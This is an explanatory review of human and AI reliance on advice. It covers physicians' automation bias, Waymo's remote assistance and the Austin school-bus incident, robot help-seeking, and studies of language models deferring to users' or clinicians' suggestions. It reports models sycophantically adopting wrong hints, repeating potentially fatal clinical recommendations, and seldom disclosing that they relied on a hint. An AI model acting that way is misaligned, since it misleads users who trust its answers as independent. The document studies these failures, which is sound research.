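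Explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* compared model answers with and without a supporting citation. With a citation, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%. The answers with citations may also have been more convincing in other ways. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers.

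### Judging first

A person who forms a judgement before seeing the machine's output can compare the two. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that this reduces over-reliance. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this with people comparing photographs of faces and found no significant difference in how often they agreed with wrong advice, though there were few such cases.

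Judging first may also make people less open to good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnosis in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements worked better than conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

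Having people reflect after they receive the advice may work better. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with unrestricted help from ChatGPT accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 39.7% among students who also had to complete a reflection step. Both groups still frequently followed its correct recommendations, which matters because rejecting good and bad advice alike would gain little.

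*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, tested warnings about particular answers. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in the recommendations for three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

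The ratings came from three other language models, so they gave the physicians new information about which recommendations were likely to be wrong. Some physicians may have checked the doubtful recommendations more carefully, while others may have simply trusted the ratings. If the ratings were wrong, physicians who trusted them would be no better protected than before.

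## Remote workers answering a robotaxi's questions

When a driverless taxi's software can't interpret something on the road, it sends a question to a worker in a distant office, who replies with information or advice but doesn't steer or brake. Engineers call this remote assistance. Doctors who check a machine's diagnosis must decide for themselves when to doubt it, but here the software identifies the situations that need human attention. However, the worker has only just started viewing the scene and may look at it for only seconds.

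### How the car asks and what it can refuse

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the remote worker sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. If traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, the car might ask which lane they close. The worker can also propose a path for the car to consider or ask it to use a particular lane.

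Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) says that workers answer within seconds on average. In the meantime, the car keeps driving or waiting on its own, and it usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Each request goes to an available worker with the right certification, who then moves on to another car.

The workers don't monitor the cars, so unlike the drone operators, they can't step in unasked. Waymo says a car may ask for more context even when it could proceed with confidence, which should expose some errors the car hasn't detected.

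Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the car can "use or reject" the advice. In one of the company's examples, a car waits to follow a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensor data, but the answer to a factual question is much harder to check, because the car asks only when its sensors have left the matter unclear.

Companies divide the work between car and remote worker in different ways. Motional's cars send the worker a proposed plan to approve or change, which could expose the worker to automation bias. Tesla says in its letter that its workers can override a car as a last resort, driving it directly at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has never used the tool outside training. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, rejects Waymo's distinction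 between advising and driving. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* calls the workers drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators.

### The school bus in Austin

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, on a street with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

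Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by before a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, bringing the total to six. There was no crash.

Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question. This is plausible because traffic moving past a bus is some evidence that its signals are off, but the NTSB reports only the order of events.

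The NTSB has not said what the worker could see. The video may have shown the lights and stop arms clearly, or another vehicle or poor picture quality may have hidden them. We also don't know how long the worker looked, or whether the worker understood "active signals" as intended. A worker who misread a clear picture might need more training, but one whose view was blocked needed a way to answer "I can't tell". It is unclear from the preliminary account whether the software offered that option.

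The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* raises the possibility that the worker had no US driving licence or that a slow connection delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo's workers without US licences are in the Philippines, while this one was in Michigan. The company gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, and the bus was already showing its signals before the car sent its question. But a median can't rule out a frozen picture or an unusually long delay on this call.

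The cause is still under investigation. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that the inquiry could take 12 to 14 months, so its final findings may come in early 2027.

### Would the car have waited without the answer?

The wrong answer counts as a harmful change if the car would otherwise have stayed stopped. The car had stopped correctly, but an earlier software fault gives some reason to doubt that it would have stayed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus and then set off again before the bus's signals had ended.

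Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin event. If the update worked, the worker probably turned a right choice into a wrong one. If it didn't, the car might have passed the bus anyway, but a "Yes" from the worker would presumably have prevented that. Waymo could investigate this by replaying the recorded scene with a different answer, or with none.

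In either case, the car acted on dangerous advice. Markey's office says this casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore such advice. Zoox, for instance, told the senator that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". To apply that rule, a car needs a reliable assessment of its surroundings, but the car in Austin had requested help because its assessment was uncertain. A check for collisions might not have helped either, since the lane past a stopped bus can be clear until a child steps into it.

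### The other school-bus violations

One worker's answer can't explain the whole series of violations. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus (*ODI Resume*, 2025). In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over a software fault. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the fault affected versions from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release.

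*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 violations in Austin by late January and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta violations happened before 20 August, the recalled software can't have caused those, so the problem may be older than the recall or have more than one cause.

The violations also continued after the update. In November 2026, Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that NHTSA had opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. In January, CBS News had counted at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the update, so the post-update incidents NHTSA identified probably include later ones or ones in other places.

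Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools were closed for part of that time and a car can break the law without being cited. The new inquiry is meant to establish what caused the incidents after the fix. No public account reports how many of them involved a question to a remote worker. If several did, a software update that made the cars stop correctly would not have been enough.

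How the cars compare with human drivers is also unclear. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that they perform better around school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that they commit perhaps ten times as many school-bus violations. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, but a fair comparison would require knowing how often its cars and human drivers each meet a bus that is stopped with its signals on.

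### What the companies don't publish

Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote workers assist their vehicles, and none disclosed it. The report comes from his office rather than a Senate committee, and he wants federal rules for remote assistance, but the companies' published letters support this finding. Waymo argues in its letter that the raw number of requests is not material because the car resolves most of them before a worker answers.

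This is a reasonable objection to counting requests, but the senator had also asked in what proportion of sessions human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would exclude questions that were resolved without human input. Waymo withheld it as confidential business information, along with its incident logs and operating manuals.

The staffing figures set only a loose limit on how much help each ride gets. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time in February 2026 and provided about 400,000 rides a week. Seventy workers on duty around the clock work about 42 million seconds a week, or roughly 106 seconds per ride. Some of that time goes to breaks, idle time and jobs such as checking whether a car is clean, so the average ride gets less than that. This could mean several short answers on every ride or one long intervention on every tenth ride.

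Motional's letter includes rare data on how remote help has changed over time. Help with unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of the company's remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Because these figures are shares, they show that the mix of questions changed, but not whether the total number fell.

The public record also doesn't include the number of wrong answers. Waymo says it measures workers on correctness and handling time, reviews a sample of their work, and immediately decertifies those who make mistakes until they retrain, so it must have some internal count of errors. Its independent auditor, the certification company TÜV SÜD, checked whether training and practice met an industry standard but did not publish how often the workers are right.

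To tell whether the workers help, Waymo would need to know both their error rate and how often the cars would choose wrongly on their own. Suppose workers answer 20 of 1,000 questions wrongly and the cars always follow their answers. The workers help if the cars alone would have made 100 wrong choices, but do harm if the cars would have made only 10. To measure the cars' own error rate, Waymo would have to record what each car was about to do before the answer arrived.

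Public evidence is also more likely to reveal the workers' failures than their successes. A worker who wrongly answers "No" sends the car past a bus that may have an enforcement camera, but nobody outside the company hears about it when a correct "Yes" keeps the car stopped. The Austin event shows that a remote worker can cause a violation or fail to prevent one, but not how often either happens.

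### Deciding when to ask

A car that asks for help too rarely makes avoidable mistakes, but asking too often wastes workers' time and holds up traffic. Waymo says only that its cars ask when a situation is ambiguous and more context may help. Robotics researchers have published more exact rules for when to ask. The best known is KnowNo, which *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced for robots that use a language model to plan their actions.

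Given an instruction, the language model lists several possible next steps and assigns each a probability. The robot keeps every step whose probability reaches a threshold. If only one step remains, the robot carries it out, and if more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of example tasks for which people have already marked the correct step. Let N be the number of examples and ε the share of failures the user will tolerate. The researchers note the probability that the model gave to the correct step in each example, sort these N probabilities from lowest to highest, and use the one in position

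k = (N + 1)·ε, rounded down

With 99 examples and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest probability. When a new task of the same kind is added, the probability of its correct step is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, and it misses the threshold only if it falls in the lowest ten. The correct step therefore meets the threshold at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly inflated. Statisticians call this technique conformal prediction.

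Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, with a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.30, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl is above the threshold, so the robot takes it without asking. A less reliable model would tend to give correct steps lower probabilities during calibration, which would lower the threshold and make the robot ask more often.

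In one of the 2023 experiments, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in about three quarters of the trials when it could ask for help, compared with about two fifths when it always acted on the model's first choice. But it asked for help at more than half of its steps, and at least once in about nine trials out of ten. Ren and colleagues reported that, across their experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

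Later researchers tried to reduce needless questions. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac had the language model reason about what was ambiguous, using stored examples of similar reasoning, before it chose among the options. Mullen and Manocha (2024) added a check on whether each proposed action was feasible in the robot's surroundings, so that impossible options wouldn't trigger a question. Language-model agents that do office work often have the opposite fault and rarely ask questions.

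### When the person answers wrongly

KnowNo's guarantee covers only whether the correct option survives the threshold. To turn this into a guarantee that the task succeeds, Ren and colleagues assume that the person picks the correct option when asked and that the robot can carry it out. If the robot asks in a share h of tasks and the person answers a share e of those questions wrongly, the guaranteed success rate falls to

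1 − ε − h·e

If a robot is allowed to fail at 10% of tasks, asks questions in half of all tasks and gets wrong answers to a tenth of those questions, its guaranteed success rate drops from 90% to 85%. This loss can't show up in the calibration set, because the set contains only correct answers. The guarantee is also an average over tasks like those in the set, so a robot could meet its target overall and still fail often in a rare situation.

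On the NTSB's account, the car in Austin did what a rule like KnowNo requires, since it was in doubt and it asked. It then needed a second rule for how far to trust the reply. The method that policy shaping uses for a teacher's judgements would work here too. Suppose the car put the chance that the signals were active at 90%, and that workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

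(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98)

or about 16%. That is far too high to drive past a bus that is picking up children. If the car had started at 50%, the same answer would leave a 2% chance. The NTSB hasn't published the car's own estimate, so these figures only illustrate the rule.

A wrong "Yes" causes a short wait, so a car could accept that answer immediately and require more evidence for a "No", such as a second worker's agreement. If each worker wrongly answered "No" 2% of the time and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 2,500 cases. But two workers watching the same obstructed video would tend to make the same mistake, so the second opinion would help much less.

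## Language models given a user's suggested answer

When a user suggests an answer along with a question, a language model needs a rule for how much weight to give the suggestion. Researchers call the suggestion a hint, and they measure its effect by asking a model the same question with and without it and comparing the answers. Many of them are looking for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. But a model that ignored every hint would also lose the benefit of correct ones, so the right weight depends on how reliable the source is.

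In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight three small open models (Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B) gave to hints. For each model, they picked 800 questions from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, and chose one option per question, which could be right or wrong. They added a line suggesting that option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" In other versions, the hint came from "my friend" or "my dog". Because a model's answer can vary from run to run, they ran each version of a question 500 times (200 for SmolLM3) and counted how often the model chose each option.

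### What a hint does to the odds

If a model chooses an answer with probability p, the odds of that answer are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and one of 0.88 has log-odds of about 2. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

Guo and colleagues found that, on average, a hint added roughly the same amount to the log-odds of the suggested answer whether the model had originally chosen that answer 10% or 90% of the time. The dog's hints added 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, which multiplied the odds by about 11 and 8. The professor's hints added 3.86 and 3.42, which multiplied the odds by about 47 and 31. The friend's hints had almost the same effect as the dog's.

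Multiplying the odds by a constant factor changes some probabilities much more than others. If a hint multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 11, a probability of 10% rises to 55%, 40% rises to 88%, and 90% rises to 99%. The probabilities of the other options fall but keep nearly the same ratios to one another. For example, when a hint raises the suggested answer from 40% to 88%, three other options that started at 30%, 20% and 10% fall to about 6%, 4% and 2%.

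The constant is an average across questions. The dog's influence on Qwen had a standard deviation of about 1.2, partly from sampling noise, so a hint could easily multiply the odds by 3 on one question and by 37 on another. But a model followed the dog and the friend most on largely the same questions, so its response to two sources helped the researchers predict its response to the third.

### The weight a source deserves

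Bayes' rule also prescribes a constant shift for a source of fixed reliability. Suppose a question has four options and a source picks the right one with probability r, spreading its errors evenly over the other three. If X is the right answer, the source suggests X with probability r. If another option is right, it suggests X with probability (1 − r)/3. A suggestion of X should therefore multiply the odds of X by

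r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r/(1 − r)

At r = 0.25 the source is guessing, so the factor is 1 and the probability of X should not change. At r = 0.70 the factor is 7, which raises the odds of an answer with a prior probability of 0.40 from 0.67 to 4.67, a probability of about 0.82. Below r = 0.25 the factor is less than 1, so the suggestion is evidence against X.

By this measure, Qwen followed the dog's suggestions as if they were right 79% of the time and the professor's as if they were right 94% of the time. For Gemma, the figures are 73% and 91%. These models gave each source a constant weight, as they should under Bayes' rule, but they gave the dog far too much weight.

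Guo and colleagues then added the source's accuracy to the prompts for Qwen and Gemma. On 200 questions per model, the prompt described a predictor that was correct with a stated probability and otherwise was equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. The table converts the average log-odds shifts into factors that multiply the odds.

| Stated accuracy | Factor under Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
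|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 27.1 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 57 | 54.0 | 6.8 |

A suggestion from a source with a stated accuracy of zero raised the share of runs in which Qwen chose the suggested answer from 49% to 79%, though it should have ruled that answer out. Qwen did respond to the stated accuracy, and at 95% it gave the suggestion about the right weight. Gemma hardly responded to the stated accuracy, so it gave too much weight to bad sources and too little to very good ones.

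The yardstick treats the share of runs in which a model picks an answer as its confidence in that answer. These can differ because a model that always gave its most likely answer could switch answers in every run after a small change in confidence. This could exaggerate a shift, but it can't explain why the shift went up when it should have gone down.

The models could move away from an answer when the hint directly rejected it. When the professor thought the answer was "not (X)", the average log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models apparently failed at the extra step of inferring that an answer suggested by a source that is always wrong must be wrong.

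Warnings reduced the influence of hints but did not eliminate it. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 1.5 in both models, although a sensible reader would ignore the hint or count it against the answer. In another test, the professor's hint appeared in a passage supposedly copied from a website. Adding a sentence that told the model not to trust the passage cut the factor from 39 to about 6 in Qwen and from 37 to about 8 in Gemma.

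Guo and colleagues suggest that training could produce this habit. Suppose developers give a model a reward R for choosing the suggested answer and penalise it, with weight β, for departing from its original behaviour. The best policy then adds R/β to the log-odds that the original model would give the suggested answer after the same hint, whoever the source is. The researchers trained a tiny model this way, with the same reward for an informative source and a useless one, and hints from the useless source gained substantial influence. But they chose which stage of training to analyse partly because its curves looked like those of the language models, so the resemblance is weak evidence that real models acquired the habit this way.

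### Hard questions and easy ones

A hint of a given strength is more useful on a hard question than on an easy one. Suppose a hint multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 11, and the model alone gives the right answer to a hard question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A right hint raises accuracy to 88%, a gain of 48 points, while a wrong hint lowers it to 13%, a loss of 27 points. On an easy question that the model alone gets right 91% of the time, with 3% for each wrong answer, a right hint raises accuracy by 8 points and a wrong one lowers it by 21. The user therefore has to be right at least 36% of the time for hints to help on the hard question, and at least 72% of the time on the easy one.

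In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) tested right and wrong hints on two larger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, with 100 questions from each of four collections. GSM-Hard, MATH-500 and AIME (a competition) contain mathematics problems, and UniADILR tests logical reasoning. The models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The table shows accuracy when the hint came from a professor described as a recognised authority.

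| Model and questions | No hint | Right hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AIME | 17.5% | 47.9% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o, UniADILR | 34.4% | 54.1% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o, GSM-Hard | 67.7% | 74.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 78.6% | 86.0% | 75.5% |
| Gemini, UniADILR | 41.3% | 77.3% | 34.8% |
| Gemini, GSM-Hard | 68.0% | 89.4% | 44.9% |
| Gemini, AIME | 68.5% | 94.4% | 62.9% |
| Gemini, MATH-500 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 87.7% |

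Correct hints helped most on the questions that were hardest for each model. Wrong hints lowered Gemini's accuracy on GSM-Hard by 23 points but made little difference to GPT-4o's. The researchers produced the wrong mathematical answers by multiplying the correct answer by one random number and adding another, so some were probably easy to reject. When they wrote a wrong answer as an arithmetic expression with four operations, GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM-Hard fell to 40%.

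These percentages leave out answers in the wrong format, so they understate the damage. After a wrong hint on AIME, 35 of Gemini's 100 answers were in the required format, compared with 73 without a hint. The number of correct answers in the required format fell from 50 to 22. Gemini may have used up its limited space trying to reconcile its own result with the professor's.

GPT-4o also made the opposite mistake of giving advice too little weight. When an authority gave it the right answers to the AIME problems, it still got more than half of them wrong. With K possible answers, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by (K − 1)·r/(1 − r), where r is the source's accuracy. With 1,000 possible answers, a source that is right half the time and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random should multiply the odds by 999. A specific answer to an open question therefore deserves much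 more weight than a choice among four options, unless the source tends to make the same mistakes as the model.

Users can't easily tell when a model has relied on their hint. Giving GPT-4o a professor's correct answer as a hint nearly tripled its accuracy on AIME problems, but it mentioned the hint in only 4% of its solutions. A user who suggests an answer and gets back a full derivation of the same answer may take it as independent confirmation.

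### Misleading arguments

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested eight newer commercial models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, on 20 probability exercises with counterintuitive answers. They ran each model with and without a reasoning mode, in which it works through the problem before answering. Average accuracy without hints was 59%, compared with 96% on ordinary textbook exercises.

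The researchers then added a user's wrong opinion. A wrong answer alone lowered accuracy by an average of 11% of its original value, and a wrong answer with an argument written by the researchers lowered it by 7%. When the argument came from a language model that had got the exercise wrong, accuracy fell by 34%, enough to take a model from 59% to about 39%. Every model lost accuracy, and reasoning did not clearly protect against the loss, although it had helped on the same exercises without hints.

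With only 20 exercises, the difference between 11% and 7% may be chance. The loss of 34% is harder to attribute to chance, but the borrowed mistakes could have been more tempting as well as better argued. Avena and colleagues took each one from the best-performing model that had failed the exercise. A user who asks one chatbot to check another's argument would create much the same situation.

### Telling a model not to agree

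Avena and colleagues gave only wrong opinions, so their experiment can't show what a model would lose by ignoring users. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both right and wrong opinions on 12,165 yes/no questions drawn from Chinese web searches. Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite could answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain".

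With reasoning on, Qwen answered 61.3% of the questions correctly when the user gave no opinion, 71.0% when the user's opinion was right and 56.1% when it was wrong. Its wrong answers fell from 29.3% to 25.7% when the opinion was right, and rose to 41.4% when it was wrong. On these figures, users who are right more than about 35% of the time would increase the number of correct answers, but they would also increase the number of wrong answers unless they were right at least about 77% of the time. The two thresholds differ because both right and wrong opinions led Qwen to give definite answers to many questions it had otherwise answered "Uncertain".

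When the user suggested a wrong answer, reasoning made all three models less likely to change a correct answer to "Uncertain" but more likely to change "Uncertain" to the user's answer. Qwen adopted the user's wrong answer in 56% of the cases where it had first answered "Uncertain". Reasoning also made Qwen switch from a correct answer to a wrong one more often, while DeepSeek and Doubao did so less often.

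Liu and colleagues also told the models not to accommodate the user's view unless it was factually correct. With reasoning on, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 56.1% to 63.3% when the user was wrong, but lowered it from 71.0% to 64.4% when the user was right. If users are right half the time, average accuracy barely changes. In Doubao without reasoning, when the user was wrong, the instruction cut wrong answers from 21.6% to 12.3%, but correct answers also fell from 42.1% to 37.8%, and half of all answers were now "Uncertain". That could be an improvement for medical questions, where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

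### A doctor's opinion

A language model can adopt a doctor's diagnosis even when instructed to work independently. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a trial of AI as a first or second opinion for 70 physicians. The trial used a customised version of GPT-4 with instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In a later check of 58 cases, the model's "independent" list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. A second opinion that copies the first can't catch what the first one missed, but the copying did no clear harm in this trial, since physicians scored about the same overall whether the AI went first or second.

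Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied how suggestions from simulated clinicians affect language models. They used 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model analysed a case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, with instructions to do its own analysis.

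When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models were 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it. Some of this gain probably comes from copying, since a model that repeated the list would have scored perfectly. When the list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 without reasoning, and 1.7 to 4.4 for GPT-5 with more reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had no significant drop.

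The misleading clinician also recommended next steps that could harm the patient. Over 20 runs per case, the models on average repeated 32% of the potentially fatal recommendations at least once. Keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced this to 5% and retained 73% of an expert's helpful ones. In tests on three models, starting the clinician's input with an admission of low confidence recovered most or all of the lost accuracy without reducing the benefit of expert input. By contrast, the instruction that Liu and colleagues tested reduced the benefit of correct opinions. The format may explain the difference, because a model can add a doctor's suggestion to a list without dropping its own, but it must choose one answer to a yes/no question.

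Lopez and colleagues also argued with the models once each had settled on a diagnosis. They measured corrigibility, the share of wrong diagnoses that a model corrected after an argument for the right one, and susceptibility, the share of right diagnoses that it gave up after an argument for a plausible wrong one. In the earlier formula, c is corrigibility multiplied by the probability that the clinician is right, and s is susceptibility multiplied by the probability that the clinician is wrong. The table uses this calculation for a model that is initially wrong in 40% of cases, assuming that the clinician's errors are unrelated to the model's.

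| Model | Corrigibility | Susceptibility | Change with a clinician right 80% of the time (points) | Change with a clinician right 50% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | +20.4 | −9.1 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | +22.2 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | +7.7 | +3.4 |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | +3.0 | +0.4 |

GPT-4o changed its answer in response to almost any argument, so its results depended entirely on who was arguing. GPT-5 with more reasoning was the best of the four models at telling good arguments from bad ones, but it changed its answers so rarely that a good clinician could correct only about a quarter of its mistakes. GPT-5 without reasoning gained nearly three times as much from a good clinician as GPT-5 with more reasoning did.

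Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis didn't have a consistent effect. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a right diagnosis 46% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, and 17% of the time when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving way 43% of the time with reasons and 74% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine explicit reasons more critically and treat an assertion as a doctor's authoritative judgement.

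### Larger models and real users

Guo and colleagues used small models because hundreds of runs per question would have been too expensive on large ones. Larger models also move towards users' suggestions, but nobody in these experiments tested whether their log-odds shift by a constant amount, or whether they would follow a source with a stated accuracy of zero. Gemini 3 Pro's resistance to misleading clinicians suggests that some larger models might do much better. The commercial models tested here all date from before mid-June 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

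A model's response in one setting is also a poor guide to its response in another. A professor's wrong answer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by at most about three points on each of the four collections, but the model abandoned 97% of its correct diagnoses when a clinician argued for a wrong one. The professor's wrong mathematical answers were random numbers, while the clinician gave a plausible diagnosis with supporting reasons.

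Real users' mistakes are more like the clinician's, because people tend to choose wrong answers that look right. A suggestion of a tempting answer therefore deserves less weight. If a user is right 70% of the time but all the errors fall on one tempting option, a suggestion of that option should multiply its odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, instead of the 7 that applies when errors are spread evenly. A model that has learned how accurate its users are would still give their suggestions too much weight on the questions that mislead people. Users have no reason to mislead a model on purpose about exam questions, but a customer haggling with an AI shopkeeper clearly does.

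## People working alongside language-model agents

A language model that answers an exam question has one chance to use advice. An agent that books flights or writes software works through many steps, so a person can advise it before it starts, comment on a half-finished result or block an action at the last moment. Small corrections can add up to a large gain. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the task, it will complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time. A person who corrected half of the wrong steps would raise this to 60%, but only to 41% if they also spoiled 2% of the right steps.

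Advice can also prevent more work and expense if it comes before the agent acts. One sentence is enough to tell an agent that a customer wants economy class before it books the flight, but correcting the booking afterwards may require a cancellation fee and a second booking.

### A benchmark with simulated people

HAS-Bench, the test by Wu and colleagues, has 397 tasks in six domains: customer service for a shop, a telephone company and an airline, plus coding, research planning and bargaining. The researchers tested three of its five levels of human involvement. At the lowest, the agent works alone. In an "equal partnership", the agent can ask for information, comments or approval, and the person mostly replies. At the third level tested, meant to represent a human-led process, the person also volunteers one prepared message at a fixed point.

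GPT-4.1 simulated the users in these experiments and also judged whether the agents' work met written requirements. The five agents were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, although the benchmark appeared in July 2026. The only human participants were four reviewers, who checked a sample of 79 tasks for realism and sound scoring.

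Wu and colleagues report that agents working with a partner solved up to 65.4% of the tasks they had failed alone, and that their scores, which give partial credit, rose by up to 36.7 points. Both figures come from GPT-4.1 on the 30 research tasks, where it solved 4 alone and 20 with a partner. Across all models and domains, the success rate rose by an average of 8.4 points and the score by 11.5.

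The published percentages are precise enough to work out how many of the 397 tasks each agent gained and lost when it had a partner.

| Agent | Solved alone | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Solved with partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 73 (24%) | 22 (24%) | 141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69 | 69 (21%) | 19 (28%) | 119 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56 | 80 (23%) | 26 (46%) | 110 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73 | 55 (17%) | 38 (52%) | 90 |
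| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 3 (1%) | 4 (100%) | 3 |

With human help, GPT-4.1 solved about a quarter of the tasks it had failed alone, but failed about a quarter of those it had solved. Its overall success rate still rose substantially because it had failed more than three quarters of the tasks alone. By the break-even formula, the same two rates would lower the success rate of any agent that could solve more than about half of the tasks alone. Newer agents may well be above that level.

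Chance probably accounts for some of the changes in both directions. The researchers ran each task once per setting, and an agent's work can vary from one run to the next. DeepSeek solved six research tasks alone and six different ones with a partner. Repeated runs without a partner would have shown how much the set of solved tasks changes by chance.

Another problem is that GPT-4.1 was both the simulated user and the judge on the research tasks, where GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini made large gains and the other three agents made none. If GPT-4.1 applies the same criteria in both roles, an agent that follows the user's comments will tend to score well with the judge too. Wu and colleagues tried other models as the simulated user on 60 tasks, and GPT-4.1 still improved, from 9 tasks solved alone to between 18 and 24, but they kept GPT-4.1 as the judge. Simulated users of any kind also answer promptly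 and have their facts ready, which real customers often don't.

### Facts withheld from the agent

Some of the gain comes from how Wu and colleagues chose the tasks. They excluded any task that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete just as well without a person. In 221 of the 397 tasks, the main obstacle is a fact or an unstated requirement that only the user knows. An agent working alone on such a task may have to guess, so its failure is weak evidence of incompetence.

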